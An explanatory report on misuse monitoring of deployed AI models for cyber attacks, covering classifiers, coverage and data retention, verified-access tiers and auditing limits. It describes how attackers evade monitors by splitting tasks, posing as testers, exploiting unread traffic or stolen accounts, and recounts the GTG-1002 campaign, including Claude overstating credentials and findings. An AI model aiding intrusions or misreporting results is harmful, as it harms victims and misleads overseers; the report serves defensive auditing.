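# Monitoring deployed AI systems for cyber misuse: what it detects, what it misses and what an auditor can conclude

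## What misuse monitoring is and what it is asked to prove

Misuse monitoring means watching how people use an AI model after its release, in order to find those who use it to do harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies sell access to large language models through chat applications, coding tools and programming interfaces (APIs). They run automated systems, called *monitors*, that read what users send and what the models send back. A monitor scores the text, or the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes while producing an answer), for signs of misuse. A high score produces a *flag*, which signals that a request, session or account needs blocking or review.

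*Cyber-offensive misuse* is the use of a model to prepare or carry out unauthorised intrusion, theft, extortion or disruption of computer systems. Criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers already use general-purpose AI in their attacks, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is acceptable. As long as a model is bad at hacking, its developer can argue that it could not help an attacker much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this an inability safety case.

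That reply no longer works for the strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws, and ways to exploit them, across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, judged early versions of the model capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once they had access. A developer that wants to release such a model has to base its argument on its safeguards instead.

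### The safeguards around a deployed model

The first safeguard is the model's training to refuse requests that the developer's policy forbids. Attackers try to get round this training with prompts called jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other AI models wrote those prompts specifically to defeat GPT models, so neither figure is the refusal rate for ordinary traffic.

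In real-time blocking, a monitor separate from the model checks the exchange while it is under way and can cut the answer off. Anthropic also has a milder option, which its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls response steering. When a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) flags that a user may want malware, the system adds instructions to the model's prompt meant to make the answer safer.

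Vetting changes how strictly the model and the blocking system treat a user. Security professionals can apply for looser limits through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI keeps monitoring the people it has vetted and tightens the limits for accounts it considers high-risk.

Monitoring after the fact is meant to find misuse that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together to find accounts whose behaviour looks bad only in aggregate. Its investigators also compare account activity with outside reports and watch forums where attackers might gather. OpenAI also looks for patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions", according to a company statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*.

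Account bans come last, and their effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open a new account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs bans with identity checks, so that a banned user has trouble returning and attracts suspicion by trying.

### One request, from user to reviewer

Suppose a user gives Astra a compiled program (the machine-readable form, without the source code its programmers wrote) and asks the model to find a security flaw in it and write working code to exploit the flaw. The model may refuse. If it starts to answer, the exchange passes through the stages that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes.

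OpenAI's system starts with a fast classifier that checks only whether the conversation touches cybersecurity or biology, the two subjects it covers. If it does, the text goes to a slower model, the "safety reasoner", which places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations. When these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output to the user, runs a separate check, and then blocks the answer or lets it continue. Anthropic also screens in stages for Opus 5. A small probe on the activations screens all traffic and passes what it flags to a larger classifier.

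If an account's activity crosses a threshold, OpenAI may next send the account for deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", human review. The result can be closer monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for trusted access, loss of the advanced capabilities, suspension or a ban. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement, describes human reviewers who also audit the automated systems and decide edge cases. In serious cases, investigators reconstruct what the user did and, where the evidence allows, identify them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also describes using the findings to improve the classifiers and, where relevant, sharing those findings with governments and other partners.

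Because these stages run in order, the exploit request never reaches the safety reasoner if the fast classifier passes it as harmless. Reviewers won't see it either, unless something else about the account attracts attention or someone outside sends a tip.

### Stopping misuse and proving its absence

Monitoring is used to stop misuse, by interrupting answers and exposing accounts, and to provide evidence that little misuse gets through. Developers tend to report on the two together, but a monitor can be good at stopping misuse without providing that evidence. The table shows why, using an invented example of 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are misuse.

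| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Legitimate use | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of it:

- The *base rate* is the share of all sessions that are misuse: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- *Recall* is the share of actual misuse that the monitor flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate use that the monitor flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
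- *Precision* is the share of flags that turn out to be misuse: 15 of 64, or about 23%, which is low mainly because misuse is rare.

No developer has this table for its real traffic. It knows that 64 sessions were flagged and, if its reviewers judge correctly, that 15 of them were misuse. It doesn't know how many of the 936 unflagged sessions were also misuse. Recall is 75% if 5 of them were, and 10% if 135 were. In either case, the developer's records would show 64 flags, 15 confirmed cases of misuse and 15 banned accounts.

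Published enforcement figures have this defect. The actions they count may all have been right and useful, but the figures don't measure the misuse that went on undisturbed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, and its *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million for the same months of 2024. Both figures cover violations of every kind, with no separate count for cyber. The increase of about a third may reflect more users, more abuse or better detection. Part of it may also come from a broader definition, since the later page lists breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions, while the earlier one names only the Usage Policy. OpenAI's count of more than 40 networks disrupted between February 2024 and the report that Gizmodo covered has the same limits.

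The share of appeals that succeed is not a reliable measure of a monitor's false-positive rate, or how often it wrongly flags legitimate users. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, about 4% of those appealed. But appeals amounted to only about 3% of bans in the period. They include some from users without a good case and miss users who had one but didn't appeal.

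Developers measure recall on test examples. For Opus 5, Anthropic defines recall as the share of harmful examples flagged, measured on a collection it compiled by category. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators want the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not yet observed. These tests may understate recall in deployment if the examples are harder than typical misuse, and OpenAI says it built its examples to be challenging. They may also overstate recall if the examples omit methods that nobody at the company has thought of.

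Recall also doesn't account for traffic that the monitor never reads. The share of traffic it does read is its *coverage*, which is meaningful only when the developer reports it separately for each product, cloud platform and type of customer. (Anthropic uses "cyber harm coverage" to mean what is called recall here.) If a monitor reads 80% of traffic and has a recall of 75% on what it reads, it flags 60% of all misuse, provided that misuse is spread evenly across the traffic. The figure would be lower if attackers favored the unread 20%, as they have every reason to do.

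*Residual risk* is the harm still expected from misuse after all safeguards have acted. It depends on both the number of missed sessions and what they achieve. OpenAI's worst scenarios for Astra include a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. One missed case of that sort would do more harm than a great many missed attempts at petty fraud, but a recall figure that counts every session equally does not reflect this difference.

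### What makes cyber misuse hard to see

A security tester with a client's permission to break into its network needs the same scans and exploits as an attacker, and may ask for them in the same words. Such a *dual-use request* doesn't show which of them is asking. OpenAI's tests of vetted access show how much a model's help can depend on what OpenAI believes about the user. On tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit (code showing that a flaw can really be used), Astra completed 2.4% under standard safeguards and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders.

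Anthropic also restricts use by technique. Opus 5 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for anyone, because programmers need this to write secure software, but Anthropic's classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. The company acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program. The rule also doesn't stop attackers from searching for vulnerabilities in open-source software, since its source code is public.

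Much of the harm happens on machines that the developer cannot see. A cyberattack has several steps: reconnaissance, finding a weakness, developing the attack, executing it, keeping access and carrying out the objective. A model may help with one step and have no part in the next. The developer sees the conversation and, where the model operates software itself, the commands and their results. It does not see whether the server at the other end belongs to the user, or where code goes after the user copies it. Whether an exploit is an offence or legitimate work depends on such facts outside the conversation. By contrast, when Anthropic compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, a match is close to proof because possessing the file is itself the offence.

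The provider may not even know who the user is. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* explains that a business building its own product on Anthropic's API chooses whether to pass on identifiers for its customers. Without them, thousands of people may look like a single account. Some customers also have agreements that the provider will keep no record of their prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that a user can assemble a harmful operation from individually permissible steps spread across sessions, accounts, products and tools. It also acknowledges that a thief who takes over a vetted account gains its trusted status.

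### The claim to be tested

Developers nevertheless have to reach a verdict before each release. For Astra, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The Google DeepMind researchers set a similar standard, that misuse risk be "tolerably low". Neither phrase specifies a numerical threshold. OpenAI based its decision on an internal report and published only a summary, because the full version contains details that could help attackers.

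Clymer and colleagues show how such a verdict could be made checkable. Their hypothetical developer sets a threshold for expected harm, measured for instance in deaths or financial damage per year. It estimates the expected harm if the model did not exist, and then if the model were available without safeguards. Next, a red team (people with an incentive to defeat the safeguards) tries to get answers to a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how many hours each answer takes. A separate test estimates the time that account bans would add. The developer combines these hours with an estimate of how long would-be attackers are willing to persist to estimate the risk that the safeguarded model adds. It does not release the model if the result exceeds the threshold. After release, it keeps testing and acts before the estimate reaches the threshold.

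This calculation relies mainly on how much effort skilled people need to get past the safeguards, and hardly at all on the number of flags or bans. That evidence holds only if the list of requests resembles what real attackers want, the red team is more capable than those attackers, and the developer can repair a failure in time. The example allows one month for the repair, an admittedly arbitrary figure. It also assumes that only novices with less than $30,000 to spend are a concern. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes well-resourced attackers, so applying the example to Astra would require further argument.

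An outside auditor, whether the developer invites one or a law requires one, faces the same problem with less access to the evidence. The auditor has to judge the claim that the developer's monitoring keeps cyber misuse of its models at an acceptable level, even though most of the sessions the claim covers left no trace.

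## Deciding which behaviour to look for

How much misuse a monitor catches depends on what its developer counts as misuse, so the developer's written rules are the place to start. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids eight kinds of computer and network compromise, including exploiting vulnerabilities, bypassing security controls, writing malware and flooding systems with traffic to knock them offline. Six of the eight entries apply only when the work is unauthorised. An exception to the whole list allows users to do security research, run tests and build tools on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI bans "cyber abuse", which it defines as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. Its definition includes dual-use work by someone who has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or goes beyond what the owner authorised.

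A monitor cannot apply either rule as written, because the only evidence of authorisation in the conversation is usually the user's own claim, which may be false. Developers therefore have the monitor classify the kind of work the user requests. They sort these kinds by how often people do them for legitimate reasons and how much damage an attacker could do with them.

### From a policy to a score

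Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes two classes of work that the company's classifiers block. "Prohibited use" almost always serves an attack. "High-risk dual use" has real defensive applications but could do serious harm. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists a third class, "dual use", which is mostly benign. The table combines these three classes with the everyday security work that Anthropic leaves open to everyone.

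| Class | Examples | Ordinary users | Verified security workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, computer worms, mass theft of data | Block | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, building offensive tools | Block | Allow, depending on the approval |
| Dual use | Searching for vulnerabilities | Allow in the user's own source code | Allow |
| Everyday security work | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting alerts | Allow | Allow |

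This sorting blocks some defenders by design, such as those who need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Under Anthropic's policy, being blocked is therefore not in itself a violation.

A monitor's measured performance depends on whether its flags are checked against a class of behaviour or against actual misuse. Suppose a classifier flags a penetration tester (someone whom a company pays to break into its systems) for asking for an exploit. The flag is correct for the class "exploit development" but is a false positive for misuse. A developer can therefore report excellent recall and few false positives for the class while knowing little about how well the monitor separates attackers from defenders, so a reader of such figures needs to know whether the developer measured detection of the class or of misuse.

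The classes also change from model to model. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the classifiers on Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than those on Claude Fable, another Anthropic model. Part of the reason is that Anthropic now allows vulnerability searches in source code. An auditor can't tell from this drop whether misuse fell or detection got worse, because the two sets of classifiers target different behaviour.

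Some misuse doesn't fit any class of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an operation linked to Korean-language malware whose members asked for help with browser extensions, a sample privacy policy for an app store and faulty connections to cryptocurrency services. Many of these requests could have come from any software developer and were suspicious only because of who made them. OpenAI disabled the accounts and found no evidence that its models had given the group abilities beyond what was already publicly available.

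### A catalogue of what attackers do

With only four broad classes, a developer cannot tell whether its monitor would recognise, say, the theft of passwords from a computer's memory. The security industry uses a more detailed catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. ATT&CK has 14 *tactics*, which are the aims an attacker pursues at different stages, such as reconnaissance, stealing credentials or *lateral movement* (going from one compromised machine to others in the same network). Under each tactic it lists *techniques*, the ways of achieving that aim, each with an identifier. For example, "Develop Capabilities" is T1587, and its sub-technique for writing malware is T1587.001.

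A developer can use the catalogue as a checklist, by writing test examples for each technique and seeing which examples its monitor flags. The developer can also label confirmed cases of misuse with the same identifiers, to learn which techniques attackers seek help with. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) labelled a year of cases this way at Anthropic, where they work, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*.

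The analysis drew on accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, some found by automated safeguards and others by the company's investigators. It covered the 832 accounts with enough detail about the activity to identify techniques. The researchers summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 distinct techniques, counting sub-techniques, and all 14 tactics.

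That works out at about 17 observations per account. Since the median account used 16 distinct techniques, each observation seems to record roughly one technique used by one account, no matter how often the account used it. If so, the data show what attackers asked for, but not how many requests they made or how quickly.

The study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so its percentages describe the misuse Anthropic already knew how to find. Attacks on cloud infrastructure and on Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage staff accounts, are common in real intrusions but appear less often in the data. Attackers may rarely ask Claude about them, or Anthropic's detection may miss those who do. The study also has no comparison group of legitimate security workers, so it can show that one banned account looks more dangerous than another, but not how many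 innocent users a monitor would flag if it looked for the same techniques.

### How Anthropic scores risk

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score. It is the sum of three parts:

- *Threat* (0 to 35 points) covers how clear the user's malicious intent is, their technical skill, any links to known attackers and their efforts to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the user's prompts and use of tools.
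- *Vulnerability* (0 to 35 points) covers how far the model could enable the harm, and through which product. The API and coding agents such as Claude Code score highest because they can automate actions.
- *Impact* (0 to 30 points) covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators.

Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any one of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that the other scores still count when one factor is missing or unknown. A hypothetical account might score 30 for threat and 30 for vulnerability because its owner openly plans an attack and has obtained working malware from the model. If investigators know of no victim and score impact as 0, multiplication gives 0 and addition gives 60. Developers want to catch such an account before there is a victim.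 They also want to catch an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a self-spreading exploit without malicious intent.

The score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed or how much damage it would do. An account scoring 80 is not twice as dangerous as one scoring 40, and adding up the scores does not give an estimate of residual risk.

### Which techniques go with high risk

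Writing malware was the most common use, found in 560 accounts (67.3%). Nearly as many (64.7%) used Claude to disguise files or code to evade security software, and about 55% sought ways to disable or tamper with such software. Most of this is preparation, which an attacker can finish before touching a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues found no stronger marker of high risk than lateral movement, though it appeared in only 54 accounts (6.5%). Those accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Several other techniques that attackers use inside a network, including stealing stored credentials and installing web shells (small programs that let an intruder control a web server), were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than in the whole group. Common techniques such as targeted phishing appeared about equally often among the highest-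 and lowest-risk accounts.

The link between lateral movement and risk may partly result from how the researchers built the risk score, because they say lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities. They removed technical skill from the score before testing how skill relates to risk, but they report no similar check for lateral movement. They also don't compare the scores with an independent measure, such as victims' losses.

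Even if the link is real, an alarm based only on lateral movement would miss most accounts at medium risk or above. Their share was 33% in the first half of the year and 56% in the second, so they numbered at least 270 of the 832 accounts, five times as many as used lateral movement. An alarm for malware development would catch far more accounts, but it wouldn't help investigators decide which to examine first.

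Technical skill and the number of techniques used, which investigators have traditionally relied on, were weak guides to risk. Their correlations with the rest of the risk score were 0.28 and 0.27, so a straight-line relationship accounts for only about 8% and 7% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) offers a likely reason: the model supplies the skill. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Choice of product was also a weak guide. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, and people who used only the chat application, only the API or only coding agents had similar risk profiles.

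Attackers' habits also shifted during the year. Observations of phishing fell by 8.6% and of capability development by 12%, while observations of account discovery, which usually means the attacker is already inside a network, rose by 8.9%. Guru and colleagues expect work inside networks to become routine among attackers using AI. If so, such work will become less useful for identifying the most dangerous of them, and a monitor tuned to this year's list will need retuning.

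### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) shows more clearly what a list of techniques leaves out. It describes a campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

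The group built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several instances of Claude. The framework connected these instances to ordinary open-source hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of letting a model operate other software. It also tracked the attack's progress, collected the results and determined when to start the next stage. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Members of the group also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

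A person chose the target. Claude then scanned its systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit one and tested that the code worked. In one example this took between one and four hours. An operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Once inside, Claude collected credentials, tried them on other systems and mapped the network. In another intrusion, Claude copied a database, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. An operator approved what to take out.

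Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, when the attack was sustained enough to trigger its monitoring. By then some of the intrusions had succeeded. Over the next ten days, investigators established the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and notified victims and authorities. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began or what threshold it crossed, so an outsider cannot work out how long it went unnoticed. The case is good evidence that the monitoring can expose a state-sponsored operation, but much weaker evidence that it can do so before anyone is harmed.

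Guru and colleagues later gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. Yet it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which is similar to dozens of medium-risk actors, and several low-risk actors used more techniques. ATT&CK has identifiers for scanning a network, stealing a key and logging in to another machine, but not for an AI agent that does all of these in sequence and chooses each step from the results of the last. The list of techniques therefore left out the feature that the researchers considered most dangerous. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK might record it.

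The score of 100 needs some caution because investigators assigned it after a full investigation, when they knew who the attackers were and which intrusions had succeeded. A monitor reading the traffic in September would have had far less information. GTG-1002 is also a single case, and Guru and colleagues don't report how many of the other actors ran similar autonomous agents. The claim that orchestration separates the worst attackers from the rest is plausible, but they haven't tested it across the dataset the way they tested skill and the number of techniques.

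### Scoring how the work is organised

The case does show that scoring only the content of requests can rank a highly automated espionage campaign alongside the work of mediocre criminals. A monitor therefore also has to score *orchestration*, meaning how the user has arranged for the model to carry out a series of actions and how much the user lets the model decide.

GTG-1002 left several traces of this kind. At its peak, the framework made thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second, far faster than a person can type. Claude took in large amounts of data and wrote comparatively little text, because it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. It worked on several targets in parallel and resumed campaigns over several days. Above all, the work progressed from scanning to exploitation to the use of stolen credentials, with only brief human approvals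 in between.

Most of these traces are harmless in isolation. A company that runs an agent overnight to test its own software also produces fast, automated, long-running traffic, as does almost any large programming job. A monitor that scored only speed and autonomy would flag many of a coding agent's best customers. The useful signal is offensive content combined with autonomous progress from one stage of an attack to the next, although this would also flag an authorised automated penetration test.

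Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is extending its classifiers to the techniques associated with high scores, and is developing signals to detect when a model executes several steps autonomously, decides to move to a new target, or uses tools through MCP in an attack. Guru and colleagues give no recall or false-positive rate for any of these signals, so an auditor can conclude that Anthropic is looking for the right behaviour, but cannot yet conclude that the signals detect it.

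### Verified access for defenders

Every scheme described so far blocks or flags some people doing legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security worker Graham Helton describes how Claude Code rejected his request as an apparent violation. He applied for verification, and a few days later Anthropic approved him for dual-use work, but not for ransomware.

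Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which he joined, had a single access level until October 2026, when the company divided it into three.

| Anthropic's tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
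| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

The checks become stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government identity document. A company's internal team applying for Red Team Access has to document its security programme and its testers' experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. In every tier it still forbids some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It also forbids any request with stated malicious intent, but this rule will catch only attackers who reveal their intent.

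OpenAI began its equivalent in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* and now runs it under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, while Daybreak Red is for advanced testing and gives approved organisations access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% under normal conditions and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue access made almost no difference on this test because it removed the separate blocking system but did not change the model's own training to refuse. An auditor told that a developer has "lifted safeguards" for some customers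 should therefore ask which safeguards were lifted.

Under these schemes, whether a request counts as misuse now also depends on the user, the model and the purpose. An exploit request that Anthropic blocks for an ordinary user is legitimate from an approved tester who has permission to test that system. OpenAI loosens its refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol, but requires Red approval for the same treatment on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's approval covers work on an organisation's own systems by default, and a firm that tests its clients' systems needs separate permission. Without it, the firm breaks Anthropic's terms even if the client has authorised the test and nobody is harmed.

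A monitor that flags exploit development is of little use once an account has permission to develop exploits. Misuse of such an account would show up as a departure from the approved work, such as attacks on systems that belong to someone else or activity by people outside the named team. Verification establishes who the customer is and what security controls it claims to have, but not whether each later test is authorised or whether the person using the account is still the one the developer approved.

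Both companies try to make approved accounts harder to steal. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with hardware security keys since September 2026. Anthropic requires organisations in its two higher tiers to use login methods that resist phishing, and extends this to Defense Access from 15 December 2026.

An application also describes the team and its intended work, so the developer can compare the account's later behaviour with that description. Investigators can do this only if they can read what the account did. Anthropic therefore makes data retention and human review of automated flags default conditions of its programme, although organisations already exempt from retention for its most capable models can join without it.

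## Establishing which traffic the monitor can see

A monitor can't detect misuse in traffic it doesn't read, however well the developer chooses which behaviours to look for, and no one can compare requests that the developer has already deleted. An auditor therefore needs an inventory of coverage that lists every route to the model and what the developer monitors on each.

The inventory has to record two kinds of coverage. *Request-level coverage* is the share of traffic in which a monitor checks each exchange as it happens. *Cross-request coverage* is the share in which a monitor can also compare several requests, sessions or accounts. A developer can check single exchanges without storing anything, but it can compare today's request with last week's only if someone has kept last week's. The main obstacle to cross-request coverage is *zero data retention*, an arrangement in which the provider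 does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them.

### Drawing up the inventory

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes asking where the provider stores private data, how long it keeps the data and what it does with it. An inventory also needs to show which monitors read the data and who runs them.

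The answers depend on the model as well as the route. Anthropic applies its strictest retention rule to covered models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier ones and would raise the risk from misuse. In November 2026 the newest covered models were Claude Fable 5.2, which was generally available, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only approved partners could use.

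The table describes Fable 5.2 as of late November. Most of it comes from Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and *API and data retention*.

| Route to Fable 5.2 | Monitoring | How long the text is kept | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | Request-level and cross-request | At least 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers |
| Direct API, standard terms | Request-level and cross-request | 30 days, or up to 2 years if flagged | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag |
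| Claude Code | Same as the account it runs under | Same as that account | Same as that account |
| Amazon Bedrock, standard terms | Request-level, plus later scanning by Amazon | Up to 30 days, inside Amazon's cloud | Amazon staff |
| Interim zero retention | Request-level only | Not kept unless flagged | Nobody, unless flagged |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Request-level and cross-request | 30 days, in the customer's storage | No staff at Anthropic or the cloud provider |
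| Verified security users | Request-level and, by default, cross-request | Depends on the route | Reviewers of automated flags, by default |

Claude Code follows the retention settings of the consumer subscription, company workspace or cloud account through which the programmer uses it. For companies on the Claude for Enterprise plan, Anthropic has to switch on zero retention for Claude Code separately, and the arrangement covers only Anthropic's direct platform. A single figure for "coding agents" would hide these differences, so the developer should break it down by type of account. The breakdown matters because most of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code.

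Cloud platforms need separate rows too, because different companies hold the data. Anthropic handles the data itself when customers reach Claude through Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the retained text stays with the cloud provider. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* confirms that Amazon doesn't share it with the companies whose models it hosts. Anthropic's investigators therefore can't compare text from a suspicious Bedrock account with text from a suspicious account on Anthropic's own platform. The same document describes the later scanning as automated, but an AWS announcement reproduced by HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS* also provides for human review by Amazon staff.

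Organisations already exempt from retention can join Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program without giving up the exemption. Such an organisation could have both looser limits on what the model will do and no monitoring across requests.

A misuse monitor also may not read all the text that a provider stores. Anthropic keeps batch jobs (large sets of requests that it processes together) for 29 days and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them, even for customers with zero retention. It does so because those features can't work otherwise, so the storage doesn't show whether a monitor searches the material. For older models, Anthropic's documentation is unclear about whether conversations are kept by default. It states that the API does not retain them by default, but also that the 30-day rule changed nothing for organisations without a zero-retention arrangement, which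 suggests that Anthropic already kept their conversations.

OpenAI's API documentation says abuse-monitoring logs are kept for up to 30 days by default and may include prompts, answers and classifier results. Approved customers can have their prompts and answers excluded. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this exemption for particular models and customers after written notice. It may then keep encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. It may instead keep content its classifiers flag and let people review it, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that consumer ChatGPT plans have never had zero retention.

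The inventory also needs dates, because an average for the year would not show which retention arrangement applied at a given time. For example, a bank that uses Fable could have been under the 30-day rule in August, under zero retention in October and, by December, under a system that stores the data in the bank's own cloud account.

### The dispute over retention

Those changes came out of a dispute that began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic started to require 30 days' data retention for its Mythos-class models on every platform. (This class includes Fable, which is the same underlying model as Mythos with extra safeguards.) Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as state espionage, data-extortion campaigns, and jailbreaks in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic promised to delete the data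 after 30 days, unless it was flagged or the law required keeping it, and to record every case of human access in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

In a report that Metz quotes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the new rule. It also warned that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same.

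On Amazon Bedrock, customers at first had to agree to share data with Anthropic, the models' provider. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, noted that some teams had chosen Bedrock because their data never left it. Three days after the models became available there, Amazon withdrew them at the request of Anthropic, which cited a US export control directive. When Fable 5.1 came to Bedrock, Amazon kept the data itself and no longer required customers to share it with Anthropic.

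CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data would break privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a narrower and more convincing explanation. A company that lets another vendor hold its data has to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Rules may also limit who can see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. Many of these companies accepted that someone should review suspicious activity, but insisted on using their own employees.

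OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only when a system looks at several interactions together, but the companies differed over whether the developer had to hold the data and let its staff read it.

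Less than two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers hold the data themselves. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and opened it as a public beta on 23 November. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS leaves the request-level classifiers in place. After each exchange, it writes an encrypted record to storage in the customer's cloud account. The record may include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a Brazilian report on the product's documentation. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy after the transfer. The customer holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and keeps the log of who used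 the data, but the customer's staff can't read the records directly because EFS stores them in a protected format.

Software then searches the stored records for patterns. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* reports that Amazon and Google run this software on their own platforms, and the data stays there. The software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities. Customers have to keep the records for only 30 days, so if an attacker spreads an operation over several months, the early records may be deleted before it ends.

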